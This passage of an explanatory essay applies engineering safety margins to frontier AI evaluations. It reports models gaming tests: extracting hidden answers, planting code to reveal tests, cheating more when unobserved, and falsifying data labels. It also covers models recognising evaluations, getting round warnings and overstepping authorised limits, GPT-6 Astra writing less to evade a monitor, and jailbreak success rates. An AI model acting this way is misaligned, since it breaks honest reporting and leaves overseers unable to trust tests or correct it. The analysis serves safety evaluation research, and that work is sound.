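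Under METR's template, a developer publishes its best estimate of the score that a model with the dangerous ability would get, and a lower score below which the developer feels confident that the model lacks the ability. If these are 60% and 40% on some test, the margin is 20 percentage points, and outsiders can argue about whether that is enough. Before training a larger model, the developer also has to argue that the next step will not cross the threshold unless the necessary safeguards are in place, and a third party has to approve the argument.

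Of these rules, only the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, uses the engineers' term "safety margin" for a margin that companies commit to keep. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to include the margin when they decide whether the risk from their most advanced models is acceptable. It has to allow for improvements in the model after the assessment, for poor elicitation and the past accuracy of similar assessments, and for safeguards that people get around or turn off. These resemble Hansson's reasons for factors of safety in engineering. Each company decides how large its margin should be.

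The code also requires elicitation to at least match what the relevant attackers could achieve. In engineering terms, this is a proof factor of 1, so the separate safety margin has to cover every error.

No margin of this kind protects against setting the capability threshold in the wrong place. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, propose starting from the amount of risk society will accept, as other industries do. Aviation, for example, has a target of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. British nuclear regulators regard a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between those limits, the decision needs more thought.

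Koessler and colleagues consider estimates of AI risk too unreliable to settle decisions directly. They recommend using an acceptable level of risk to help set capability thresholds, then relying mainly on those thresholds. This gives a reason for setting a threshold at a particular capability level, but an error in the risk estimate would shift both the threshold and the buffer.

### Acting before a threshold is confirmed

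OpenAI has gone further than the other developers in acting on suspicion. Its Preparedness Framework has two levels of hacking ability that call for extra safeguards, "High" and "Critical". In February 2026 the company treated a model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as High for the first time. It did so as a precaution, without having confirmed that the model had reached that level.

This decision had a fairly small downside. If OpenAI was wrong, some legitimate users met unnecessary obstacles. In return, OpenAI did not have to find out exactly where the threshold was, much as a satellite designer can use a factor of 2.0 and skip the strength test. Anthropic made a similar choice in the same month. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated research, but said it was getting harder to rule this out with confidence. It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway,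 as it had promised to do for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5.

The next step came on 7 August. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that after a few days of evaluations it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level. A model reaches that level if it can do either of two things without a person guiding it:

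- find and exploit previously unknown flaws, of every severity, in many well-protected critical systems;
- devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from nothing more than a general goal.

OpenAI was right to make doubt a reason for more protection. But a developer can act before confirming that a model has crossed a threshold and still be acting after the model crossed it. If Astra was Critical by September, it may well have been Critical on 7 August, when it already existed. The framework calls for stronger safeguards while a Critical model is still in development, so a warning from testing the model itself can come late. An engineer would want the warning to come from a smaller model or an earlier stage of training.

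On 1 September, 25 days later, OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. The model had scored 100% on a test of exploiting known flaws, but the company worried that it might have seen some of the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws in a widely used browser component that had come to light more recently. During that test, the model discovered and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it escaped from a well-protected browser to run commands on the computer, and separately took full control of a well-protected operating system. OpenAI thus found the threshold when the model crossed it in the laboratory. During the weeks of uncertainty, the company had delayed parts of Astra's development and release to strengthen its safeguards.

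AISI's Zero Energy results, published on 1 December, partly support the designation. The models had only a general goal and devised new techniques to reach it, which is close to the second criterion. However, the simulated network lacked the human defenders that many real networks have.

OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September despite its Critical designation, with its most advanced hacking abilities open only to a small group of testers. The company's safety case now depended on safeguards rather than on what the model was unable to do. These safeguards need their own proof test, in which the load is the effort that people put into getting round them.

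On OpenAI's collection of attempts to trick the model into helping with hacking, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol 59%. This is a large improvement, but an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made 20 would get through at least once with a probability of

1 − 0.915²⁰ = 0.83

The 83% figure is not an estimate of the real danger, because real attempts are not independent and because classifiers and account monitoring back up the model's refusals. But it illustrates why a refusal rate on a fixed set of attempts is not a proof load. The service load includes attackers who keep trying and choose each new attempt after seeing how the last one failed.

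OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in late September because the model had overstepped its authorised limits in internal tests, the same kind of weakness that AISI had just reported in GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had already released one Critical model, so a high level of hacking ability was not enough to stop another. The company treated failure under a test load as sufficient reason to keep the model from the public, without waiting for evidence that it would misbehave outside a test. An inspector would likewise reject a vessel that leaked at 125 bar, even if it might have held at 100.

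The comparison is incomplete, because an inspector who rejects a vessel knows the proof pressure and can apply it to the replacement. OpenAI released the next model in the series, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports the company's statement that the public version has stricter safeguards against high-risk help with hacking than the version AISI tested. Those safeguards address misuse, not whether GPT-6.2 Astra stays within its authorised limits. To compare it fairly with the shelved model on that point, evaluators would have to give both models the same opportunities to overstep their limits.

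## How large a safety margin AI tests would need

The designer of a pressure vessel can choose a factor of safety of 1.5 because pressure has a unit, burst tests show how much strength varies, and a relief valve limits the load in service. A developer who wants to stop a set distance short of a capability threshold likewise needs a unit of ability, the likely error in measuring it, and the worst conditions the AI model will meet in use.

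### Units of ability

Most evaluations give the percentage of tasks a model solves, which ranks models but does not show how far apart they are. Suppose a model can do any task that takes a skilled person up to an hour. It solves 50 tasks out of 100 on both test A and test B, and the developer has set the danger level at 75 on each, so the safety factor is 1.5 on both tests. On test A, the next 25 tasks take a person between 60 and 70 minutes, so a slight improvement would bring the model to the danger level. The model is much further from the danger level on test B, where the next 25 tasks take between one and 16 hours.

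METR's *time horizon* is closer to a load in bar. It is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with a four-hour horizon can do tasks four times as long as a model with a one-hour horizon can, so a factor of 4 has a clear meaning.

The margin still has to be measured in a unit that suits the danger. METR measures horizons on software tasks, and a safety margin on those may not hold for biology. The horizon is also set at a 50% success rate, which may be the wrong standard because attackers can keep trying. A model can complete longer tasks 10% of the time, so its horizon understates what a persistent attacker could do with it.

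Training compute also has a proper unit, and a developer knows how much it will use before training begins. But no reliable law connects compute to ability, as Anthropic found with its sixfold buffer, and ability can rise with hardly any new compute. In 2023, Davidson and colleagues surveyed improvements that people make after training, such as better prompts and tools, and expressed each as the increase in training compute that would have helped as much. Most improvements matched more than a fivefold increase. Some matched more than a twentyfold increase, which is enough to use up a sixfold buffer without a new training run.

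### One model, two scores

Copies of an AI model are identical, so strength does not vary between them as it does between vessels. The spread in results comes from the test, and a large source of it is the *harness*, the software that connects a model to its tasks. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* illustrates this. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions, all of which people can solve.

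In September 2026, ARC Prize published GPT-6 Astra's results with two harnesses on the same day. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
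|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test for danger, but if it did, and the danger level were 80%, the same model's best score would be 17 points below that level with one harness and 20 points above it with another. These scores are another example of why percentages make poor safety factors. Changing the harness multiplied the best score by 1.6 but divided the shortfall from a perfect score by 373.

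More effort did not always help, either. In the Standard harness, the model did worse at low effort than with none. The 99.9% run also cost less than the 62.7% run, about $19,000 compared with about $26,000, so testers could not have found the higher score just by raising the budget.

OpenAI had already measured this gap on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes turning on retained reasoning and condensed conversations. In one game, no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with the two settings on.

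The low scores puzzled OpenAI, so it looked for the cause. A developer would welcome a low score on a test of weapons knowledge, and so has less reason to look for a setting that lowered it. The size of the gap in dangerous abilities may therefore stay unknown for longer than the size of the gap in puzzle-solving did.

Readers can also mistake a harness's effect on scores for a difference between models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW itself, compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The 7.8% came from the Standard harness, where GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%.

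*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI, argues that a claim about a model's abilities is only a claim about a test configuration unless it comes with an account of how those abilities were elicited. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) accepts that testers can always find another way to improve a model's performance, and leaves open how much effort is enough.

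Developers can decide when to stop testing by matching the effort of likely attackers, but they do not always show that they have done so. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company half marks on this point because the company listed sensible techniques, such as further training and tool use, without relating them to what an attacker could do.

### When the model cheats

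A model can also distort the measurement. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. In others it planted code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. The result depended on how METR scored these attempts:

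| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. Its usual method counts cheating as failure, which may understate the horizon because a model that cheated might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting cheating as success probably overstates the horizon, because finding a flaw in a test can be much quicker than doing the work the test was supposed to require. In an evaluation of hacking, though, the ability to find such flaws is part of the danger.

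Excluding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks. The upper end of that interval is nearly 900 times the lower end. A developer would need to know the horizon much more precisely before a safety factor of 2 or 4 could mean anything.

METR instead relied on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI supplied. It judged from these that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. This judgement is reasonable, but it depends on the trend still holding for this model.

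### How long a margin lasts

A vessel's margin shrinks as its cracks grow, and a developer's margin shrinks as each new model improves on the last. If ability doubles at a steady rate, a margin lasts for

time = doubling time × log₂(factor)

METR estimated in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) that the time horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Later estimates of the doubling time, including Anthropic's in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), are closer to four months.

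| Factor in task length | Lasts, if ability doubles every 4 months | Lasts, if ability doubles every 89 days |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 months | 3 months |
| 4 | 8 months | 6 months |
| 10 | 13 months | 10 months |

METR's template for developers allows up to six months between evaluations. In that time the horizon would grow by a factor of 2.8 at the slower rate and 4.1 at the faster one, so a margin of 4 might run out before the next test. The developer also needs time to act on a bad result. If strengthening the safeguards takes three months, a developer with a margin of 4 would need to test every five months at the slower rate and a little more often than every three months at the faster one.

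Ability rises in steps, with each new model. METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in late June 2026, and OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. On ARC-AGI-3, in the same Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%, an increase that ARC Prize calls "a noticeable step-function change". Testing at fixed calendar intervals gives little protection against such a step, so developers would have to test every new model, preferably at several points during training.

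### Adding up the factor

Space engineers multiply separate factors for separate uncertainties, and a developer could do the same. Suppose that the danger begins when a model can do tasks that take a skilled person a working month, or 167 hours. METR's usual method gave GPT-5.6 Sol a horizon of 11.3 hours, with an upper limit of 40, so measurement error alone calls for a factor of about 3.5. The developer might add a factor of 2 for poor elicitation, and 1.7 for three months of growth at the slower rate:

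3.5 × 2 × 1.7 = 11.9

With a total factor of about 12, the developer would have to stop at a measured horizon of 14 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would pass if its horizon were taken as 11.3 hours, but fail if it were taken as 71. If the danger began at a 40-hour working week, the limit would be 3.3 hours. METR estimated the horizon of an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, at 2.7 hours, so it would only just have passed.

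Combining the first two errors as if they were independent, as weapons engineers sometimes do, would reduce the total from 12 to about 7. Both figures are far above the factor of 1.5 used for an aircraft wing but well below the 100 that toxicologists often use. The factor of 2 for elicitation is also only a guess. Testers have measured large elicitation gaps, as on ARC-AGI-3, but in percentage points, which nobody can convert into hours.

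Even a well-chosen safety factor is hard to apply if the danger lies beyond what the tests can measure. METR said in May 2026 that it considered measurements of time horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its existing tasks. A limit of 14 hours is just below that threshold, and a smaller safety factor would put the limit above it.

### Failures too rare to appear in a test

For some dangers, the developer needs to know how often a model misbehaves rather than how long a task it can do. By the zero-failure rule, 10,000 clean runs show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.03%. If people use the model a million times a day, there could still be about 300 failures a day. Lowering that limit to one a day would take about 3 million clean runs, and one a year would take more than a billion.

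These bounds also require test runs that resemble real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI tried to achieve this. The researchers took real conversations with an existing model, removed the last reply, and had the new model write another. They used the share of bad replies to forecast how often the new model would misbehave after release. After the release, they measured the actual rate in the same way.

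The forecasts were mostly within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was of how often it would use a web browser as a calculator while appearing to have searched for the answer. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. They attribute most of this error to differences between the simulation and the real service, which engineers may be able to remove. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

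AI testing has most lacked this kind of record, which lets a developer base a safety factor on past errors. A developer who wanted a rate below 1 in 100,000, and used the worst past error as a guide, would need a forecast below 1 in 2.1 million. But the misbehaviour in the study was common enough to count. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure that happened once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million.

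The method also had no clear advantage for GPT-5.4 over assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. It did better mainly when a rate changed by at least half, which is the kind of change a developer most needs to foresee. It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories with changes that large.

### Forecasting the worst query

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to estimate failures that have not yet happened. A model that nearly always refuses a query may still give a harmful answer if testers repeat the query enough times. Jones and colleagues call the chance of a harmful answer on any one attempt the query's *elicitation probability*. It can serve as a precursor, because a query with a chance of 1 in 1,000 is closer to causing harm than one with a chance of 1 in a billion, even if neither has caused any yet. They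 usually calculated this probability from those the model assigns to the words of one particular harmful answer, which avoided repeating the query billions of times.

They then looked at how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries. Extreme value theory, the mathematics of record highs and lows, suggests a pattern that holds for many quantities:

−log p(n) = C ÷ nᵇ

Here one query in n has an elicitation probability of at least p(n). Jones and colleagues find the constants C and b by fitting a straight line to transformed values for the ten riskiest test queries.

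Suppose that one query in 100 has a probability of at least 10⁻⁸ of producing a harmful answer, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved, and under this law it halves again with every tenfold increase in queries. One query in 10,000 should reach 10⁻², and one in 100,000 should reach 10⁻¹. A developer who tried 1,000 queries once each would probably see no harmful answer, but could predict that 100,000 queries would include one that produces a harmful answer about one time in ten.

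To check the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They made forecasts from small samples and compared them with results from much larger ones. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, their forecast of the highest probability was within a factor of ten of the actual value 86% of the time. Over a wider range of sample sizes and models, the figure was 72%.

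The average error in that wider set was a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. The method's forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, so its errors were more often on the cautious side. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the transformed values, gave forecasts that were too low in 72% of cases.

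Jones and colleagues assumed in these forecasts that the queries in use come from the same source as those in the test, and they did not study attackers who change their approach in response to the model. Their forecasts covered at most a thousand times as many queries as the tests, but a popular model may receive billions.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found a more serious weakness when they applied the method to real user prompts that a public dataset marks as toxic. They forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

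Rare inputs can cause such errors. In another of their experiments, users tried to make a model reveal a password, and 0.32% of the prompts were computer-optimised attacks. A random test of 44 prompts would contain none of these attacks about 87% of the time, but 891 prompts in use would contain at least one about 94% of the time. If the test contains none, a line through its results describes only the ordinary prompts, much as the neat line from Ko's wing panel described the wrong kind of failure.

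A better formula can't solve this problem if common prompts carry no information about rare ones. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) mentions a system that consistently gave bomb-making instructions to anyone who asked in Morse code. People discovered this only after the system's release, and testing it beforehand with ten thousand requests in plain English would not have revealed the flaw.

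Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the formula. They trained models to make the forecast accurate, which reduced its squared error by a factor of 14 to 60 in their two main experiments. Engineers do something similar when they choose a ductile steel, which stretches before it breaks. Schwarzer and Niekum's largest model was far smaller than frontier models, and they warn that a model might learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer.

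Testers can also search for rare failures deliberately, then correct for how much the search raised the failure rate. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes making an unsafe version of a model, sampling its harmful answers, and weighting each by how likely the original model was to give it compared with the unsafe version. If the unsafe version answers harmfully one time in ten, and the original is 100,000 times less likely to give each of those answers, the original's rate is 1 in a million, which testers can estimate without a million runs.

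Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, reach rare failures in stages. At each stage they keep, for example, the prompts that gave the most extreme tenth of results, then generate similar ones. Four such stages reach behaviour with a probability of 1 in 10,000. They needed as few as 200 runs to estimate how often models produce extremely long answers. But the prompts came from an artificial distribution, and they say the results do not estimate how often the behaviour would occur in real use.

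Both methods work by causing the failure, so they resemble a burst test more than a proof test. That is acceptable when the failure is an overlong answer. Schwarzer and Niekum extrapolated instead because causing many severe failures may be dangerous even during an evaluation.

### Margins without an exact factor

Developers can keep a useful margin without calculating a safety factor by testing models on tasks easier than causing the real harm, setting thresholds low, and retesting often. Each measure adds some margin, and together they could catch most models that approach a threshold gradually. METR took this approach with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It had already judged that further small improvements on GPT-5 were unlikely to let a model automate AI research or copy itself beyond human control, so it only needed to check that the new model was a small improvement, in line with the trend.

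Once models have mastered an easier task, it no longer shows how much more they can do. A model that has just learned to answer every question gets the same score as one that could run a weapons programme. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* describes this problem with GPQA and Lab-Bench, two sets of science questions that developers have used to judge biological ability. A developer can no longer use such a test to argue that a model with a top score is safe, although the score does not show that the model is dangerous.

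Hacking tests also became too easy to measure further improvement. According to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026), a company that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses had concluded by late 2025 that the public benchmarks were "totally saturated". Harder tests postpone the problem, but the harder a test is, the closer it comes to the harm itself and the smaller the safety margin.

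Low thresholds have a similar limit. Once every new model has crossed a threshold, the developer can no longer use it to decide when to stop, and the case for safety has to rest on safeguards, as it did when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

Frequent retesting requires enough testers and models that behave normally in tests. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, says that models are starting to cheat more and to learn when they are being evaluated. Repeating a test does not help if the model has learned to recognise it. In OpenAI's study, a detector labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the records from each type of conventional evaluation and about 5% of real conversations.

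The hacking company told Axios that new benchmarks should measure how much effort or money a model needs to carry out a long attack. A dollar figure would be more useful than a percentage because it can be compared with an attacker's budget. If a successful attack costs $40,000 in computing time and the attackers can afford $10,000, the developer has a margin of 4, at least until computing gets cheaper or the next model needs less of it. These tests have to run on realistic networks, and they would need stronger isolation than OpenAI and Anthropic managed in the summer of 2026 because models are getting better at breaking out of isolated test environments.

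## Inferring how AI behaves beyond the level that can be tested

Strong isolation makes testing an AI system safer by removing its chance to do lasting harm. But the worst dangers arise only when a system has that chance. Evaluators who test safely therefore have to infer how a system would behave with great power from how it behaves with little. Engineers who run a proof test make the opposite inference, from a heavier load to a lighter one.

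### One attempt at the full load

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that developers have to succeed on the "first critical try", because failing it would leave nobody to try again. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, compares this problem with engineering practice in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* Colleagues at his former firm built a component for the Parker Solar Probe, a spacecraft that flies through the Sun's outer atmosphere. They could test the component on Earth for heat and radiation, but its first full trial was the mission, where it worked.

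Byrnes expects a similar first trial for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any work as well as very able people. Developers can run some tests safely, but nobody will be able to start again if AGI systems choose badly when they first spread around the world on their own, invent new technologies and have an opportunity to take permanent control.

The argument makes three claims:

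- AI systems will eventually be able to do harm that nobody can undo.
- Until then, developers can run only tests whose failures they can contain or repair.
- Good behaviour in those tests is not reliable evidence of how the systems will behave once they can do irreversible harm.

People dispute the claim about irreversible harm, and governments or developers might prevent AI systems from ever getting that much power. The claim about tests is close to a definition of a safe test. The conclusion depends mainly on the claim about evidence, because engineers sometimes make reliable inferences about conditions they cannot test. The team that built the solar component could not test it in the Sun's atmosphere beforehand or repair it there, but it had well-tested theories of heat and radiation. Developers have no comparably good theory of AI behaviour.

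Byrnes also gives the example of people who fear that a bomb of a certain size will ignite the atmosphere. They gain nothing by first testing bombs at a tenth and then a fifth of that yield, because no bomb below the threshold would ignite it. A small explosion could still be useful if physicists measured how readily nitrogen reacts in it and used the result to calculate what a larger bomb would do. Similarly, Byrnes says that good engineering tests produce many measurements, which engineers compare with the predictions of a detailed model, and any mismatch may reveal something the model left out.

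Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also stress the role of theory in online material for their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* quotes their account of the physicist Arthur Compton, who decided he would leave the bomb project if the chance of igniting the atmosphere was above 3 in a million. The physicists could calculate whether the danger was real because they understood the laws involved. The essay has no such calculation for AI, so it uses expert opinion from a 2023 survey, in which the median estimate of the chance of human extinction was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question.

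AI developers also lack the specification that engineers start from. A sensor's specification might require it to report a quantity every few milliseconds within a stated error. Nobody can write an equivalent specification for an AI system that founds and runs a company, because the system would be valuable for doing things that nobody had thought of. Several readers of Byrnes replied that developers need to specify only what the system must not do, such as break the law. He answers that nobody knows how to guarantee that the system would comply with that either. A capable system would find loopholes in any list of prohibitions, and if developers instead told it to respect the spirit of the law, they would still have to make it obey.

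### When a system can recognise the test

Unlike steel, which behaves the same whether or not an inspector is watching, an AI system that recognises a test might behave well until the test is over. In a 2024 article in *Science*, Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell consider agents that can plan over long periods. According to *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary from Cohen's institute, CHAI, evaluators want to know whether an agent would try to escape human control, but they do not want to give it the opportunity during the test.

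A simple calculation shows why a pass may mean little. Suppose an agent is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and a safe agent always passes. An unsafe agent takes a chance to escape nine times in ten if it believes the chance is real, and never if it recognises a test. If r is the probability that it recognises the test, then

chance that an unsafe agent passes = r + (1 − r) × 0.1

| Chance that an unsafe agent recognises the test | Chance that it passes | Chance that an agent which has passed is unsafe |
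|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 9% |
| 50% | 55% | 35% |
| 90% | 91% | 48% |
| 100% | 100% | 50% |

In the last row, passing does not change the odds that the agent is unsafe. Repeating the test helps only if chance partly determines whether an unsafe agent recognises it. If r is 50% and recognition is independent each time, an unsafe agent would pass ten tests in a row only about once in 400 attempts. If it recognises either all ten or none of them, it passes them all half the time, and a third of the agents that pass are unsafe.

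Evaluators can reduce r by making the opportunity more convincing, but the most convincing opportunity is a real one, so testing a sufficiently capable agent is either dangerous or uninformative. According to CHAI, Cohen and his co-authors conclude that developers should not be permitted to build such agents, and that governments should strictly control the resources needed to build them. *Position* (2025), a paper on regulating agents by the sequences of actions they take autonomously, also warns that testing advanced agents for existential risks in real environments is dangerous.

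The dilemma applies fully only to agents that nearly always recognise a simulation. Today's models sometimes fail simulated tests, as GPT-6 Astra did, and those failures are informative. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) similarly notes that completing a task proves a model has the ability to do it. According to the paper, misuse will probably be easier to evaluate than a model's own misconduct, and evaluating the latter may prove intractable. The dilemma also assumes that an unsafe agent behaves well whenever it recognises a test, which measurements on current models only partly support.

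### Measuring evaluation awareness

Developers can look for evaluation awareness in a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before it answers. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports figures for this from OpenAI's own simulations and from Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception. Developers can also look for it in the numbers that a model computes internally, as Anthropic does. Two secondary accounts describe Anthropic's results: *Evaluation Awareness* summarizes its report on Claude Mythos Preview, and *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) covers the later Claude Mythos 5.2.

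| Model | Setting | What the evaluators counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's simulation of coding work | Written reasoning that shows awareness of a test | 2.8% of runs |
| GPT-6 Astra | The same simulation | The same | 9.6% of runs |
| GPT-5.5, extra high effort | Apollo's tests for deception and sabotage | Written reasoning about being evaluated | 27.7% of samples |
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high effort | Apollo's tests | The same | 41.1% of samples |
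| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | Apollo's tests | The same | 50.6% of samples |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic's main behaviour tests | Internal signs that the model thinks it may be in a test | About 29% of transcripts |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic's automated behaviour audits | Internal signs that awareness of a test shaped a real choice | 43% of transcripts |

Figures from different settings are not comparable. The 43% for Mythos 5.2 counts only transcripts in which awareness appeared to affect what the model did, a stricter standard than the one used for the 29%. On the stricter standard, three earlier Anthropic models scored between 32% and 36%. Cheema complains that Anthropic's report includes almost nothing about how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

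Evaluation awareness appears to be growing in models from several developers. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can also tell when they are being evaluated.

The two methods of measurement often disagree. *Evaluation Awareness* breaks down the individual turns in Mythos Preview's audits. In 6.5% of turns there were internal signs of awareness but no mention of it, in 0.8% a mention but no internal signs, and in 0.3% both. A further 9.4% were unclear. Someone reading only what the model wrote would have missed about 96% of the turns with clear internal signs. The internal readings also missed almost three-quarters of the turns in which the model mentioned a test, so neither method is a reliable check on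 the other.

Good test results can be hard to use as evidence when a model often recognises that it is being tested. In one of Apollo's tests, models labelled data for a simulated study of AI welfare. GPT-5.6 Sol falsified labels in 36 of 100 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 17 of 10,000, a rate about 200 times lower. According to OpenAI, Apollo did not consider such low rates substantial evidence that Astra was well behaved, because the model often recognised the tests and Apollo had only three days to run them.

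### Better or worse behaviour under test

Models can behave worse in tests than in real use. In OpenAI's Respecting Warnings test, a model doing office work meets a barrier, such as a refusal of access, that it should not try to get around. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study in which Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared six models' results on this test with their behaviour in similar situations in real coding work. All six respected warnings less often in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. They mentioned being evaluated in 57 to 84% of test cases and 5 to 24% of real cases.

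How often the models respected the warning depended heavily on what they thought the test was for. When a model correctly guessed that evaluators wanted it to respect the warning, it did so 61% of the time. When it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions planted in its material, it respected the warning only 23% of the time, presumably because it took the warning for one of those instructions. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could only approximately match test cases to real ones.

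Claude Fable 5.2 behaved better when it was told it was being tested, which is what people usually fear an AI will do. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) gave it a task with a tempting way to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

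The newer model cheated less even without the added line, but its behaviour also depended more on whether it was told about a test. It still cheated on an ordinary programming task with a flawed scoring system. Peralice calls the findings very tentative because they came from a couple of days' work.

The bias can go either way, so a developer cannot correct for it with a standard factor, the way an engineer might correct for a gauge that always reads 5% low.

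### Hidden and evident failures

The MIRI essay, by a former reliability engineer at ExxonMobil, uses that field's distinction between evident and hidden failures. An *evident failure*, such as a flat tyre, becomes obvious in normal use, while a *hidden failure*, such as a flat spare, goes unnoticed until someone needs the part. A valve meant to cut off the fuel to a faulty refinery furnace can be stuck open for months without causing trouble. If the furnace then develops a fault, the stuck valve can turn an expensive shutdown into a deadly fire.

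Engineers look for hidden failures by operating standby equipment. Similarly, evaluators present bait to a model in a simulation. The essay warns against training the model to pass these tests, because the training may reward it for hiding its misbehaviour or spotting the bait, which would turn an evident failure into a hidden one.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1,000 kinds of situation and the tests can detect 800 of them. Training removes 90% of the detectable ones and leaves the rest alone:

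| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Detectable by the tests | 800 | 80 |
| Not detectable | 200 | 200 |
| Total | 1,000 | 280 |
| Share that the tests miss | 20% | 71% |

The model has improved, but less than the tests suggest, and they cannot detect most of its remaining faults. The outcome would be worse if training had taught the model to conceal some of the 720 faults instead of removing them. Developers therefore need some tests that they do not use in training. OpenAI says it did not build training tasks to match its bait test for GPT-6 Astra, though it did penalise cheating in other tasks. It also wrote Respecting Warnings after it had finished training Astra. Astra tried to get round the barriers in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These precautions make it less likely that OpenAI simply trained Astra to pass the tests.

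Failures can also become harder to detect even when nobody is training a model to hide them. OpenAI found that Astra's chain of thought was less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information, and that Astra was better able to control what it wrote there. This control increased during reinforcement learning, although OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not significantly reward or penalise the written reasoning directly. In one evaluation, Astra sometimes wrote less when told about a monitor, which occasionally let it evade the monitor. Astra can also do many more tasks than earlier models without writing any reasoning. OpenAI warns that if the trend continues, it will soon be much less confident that it can detect many kinds of misbehaviour.

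### Correcting faults in small steps

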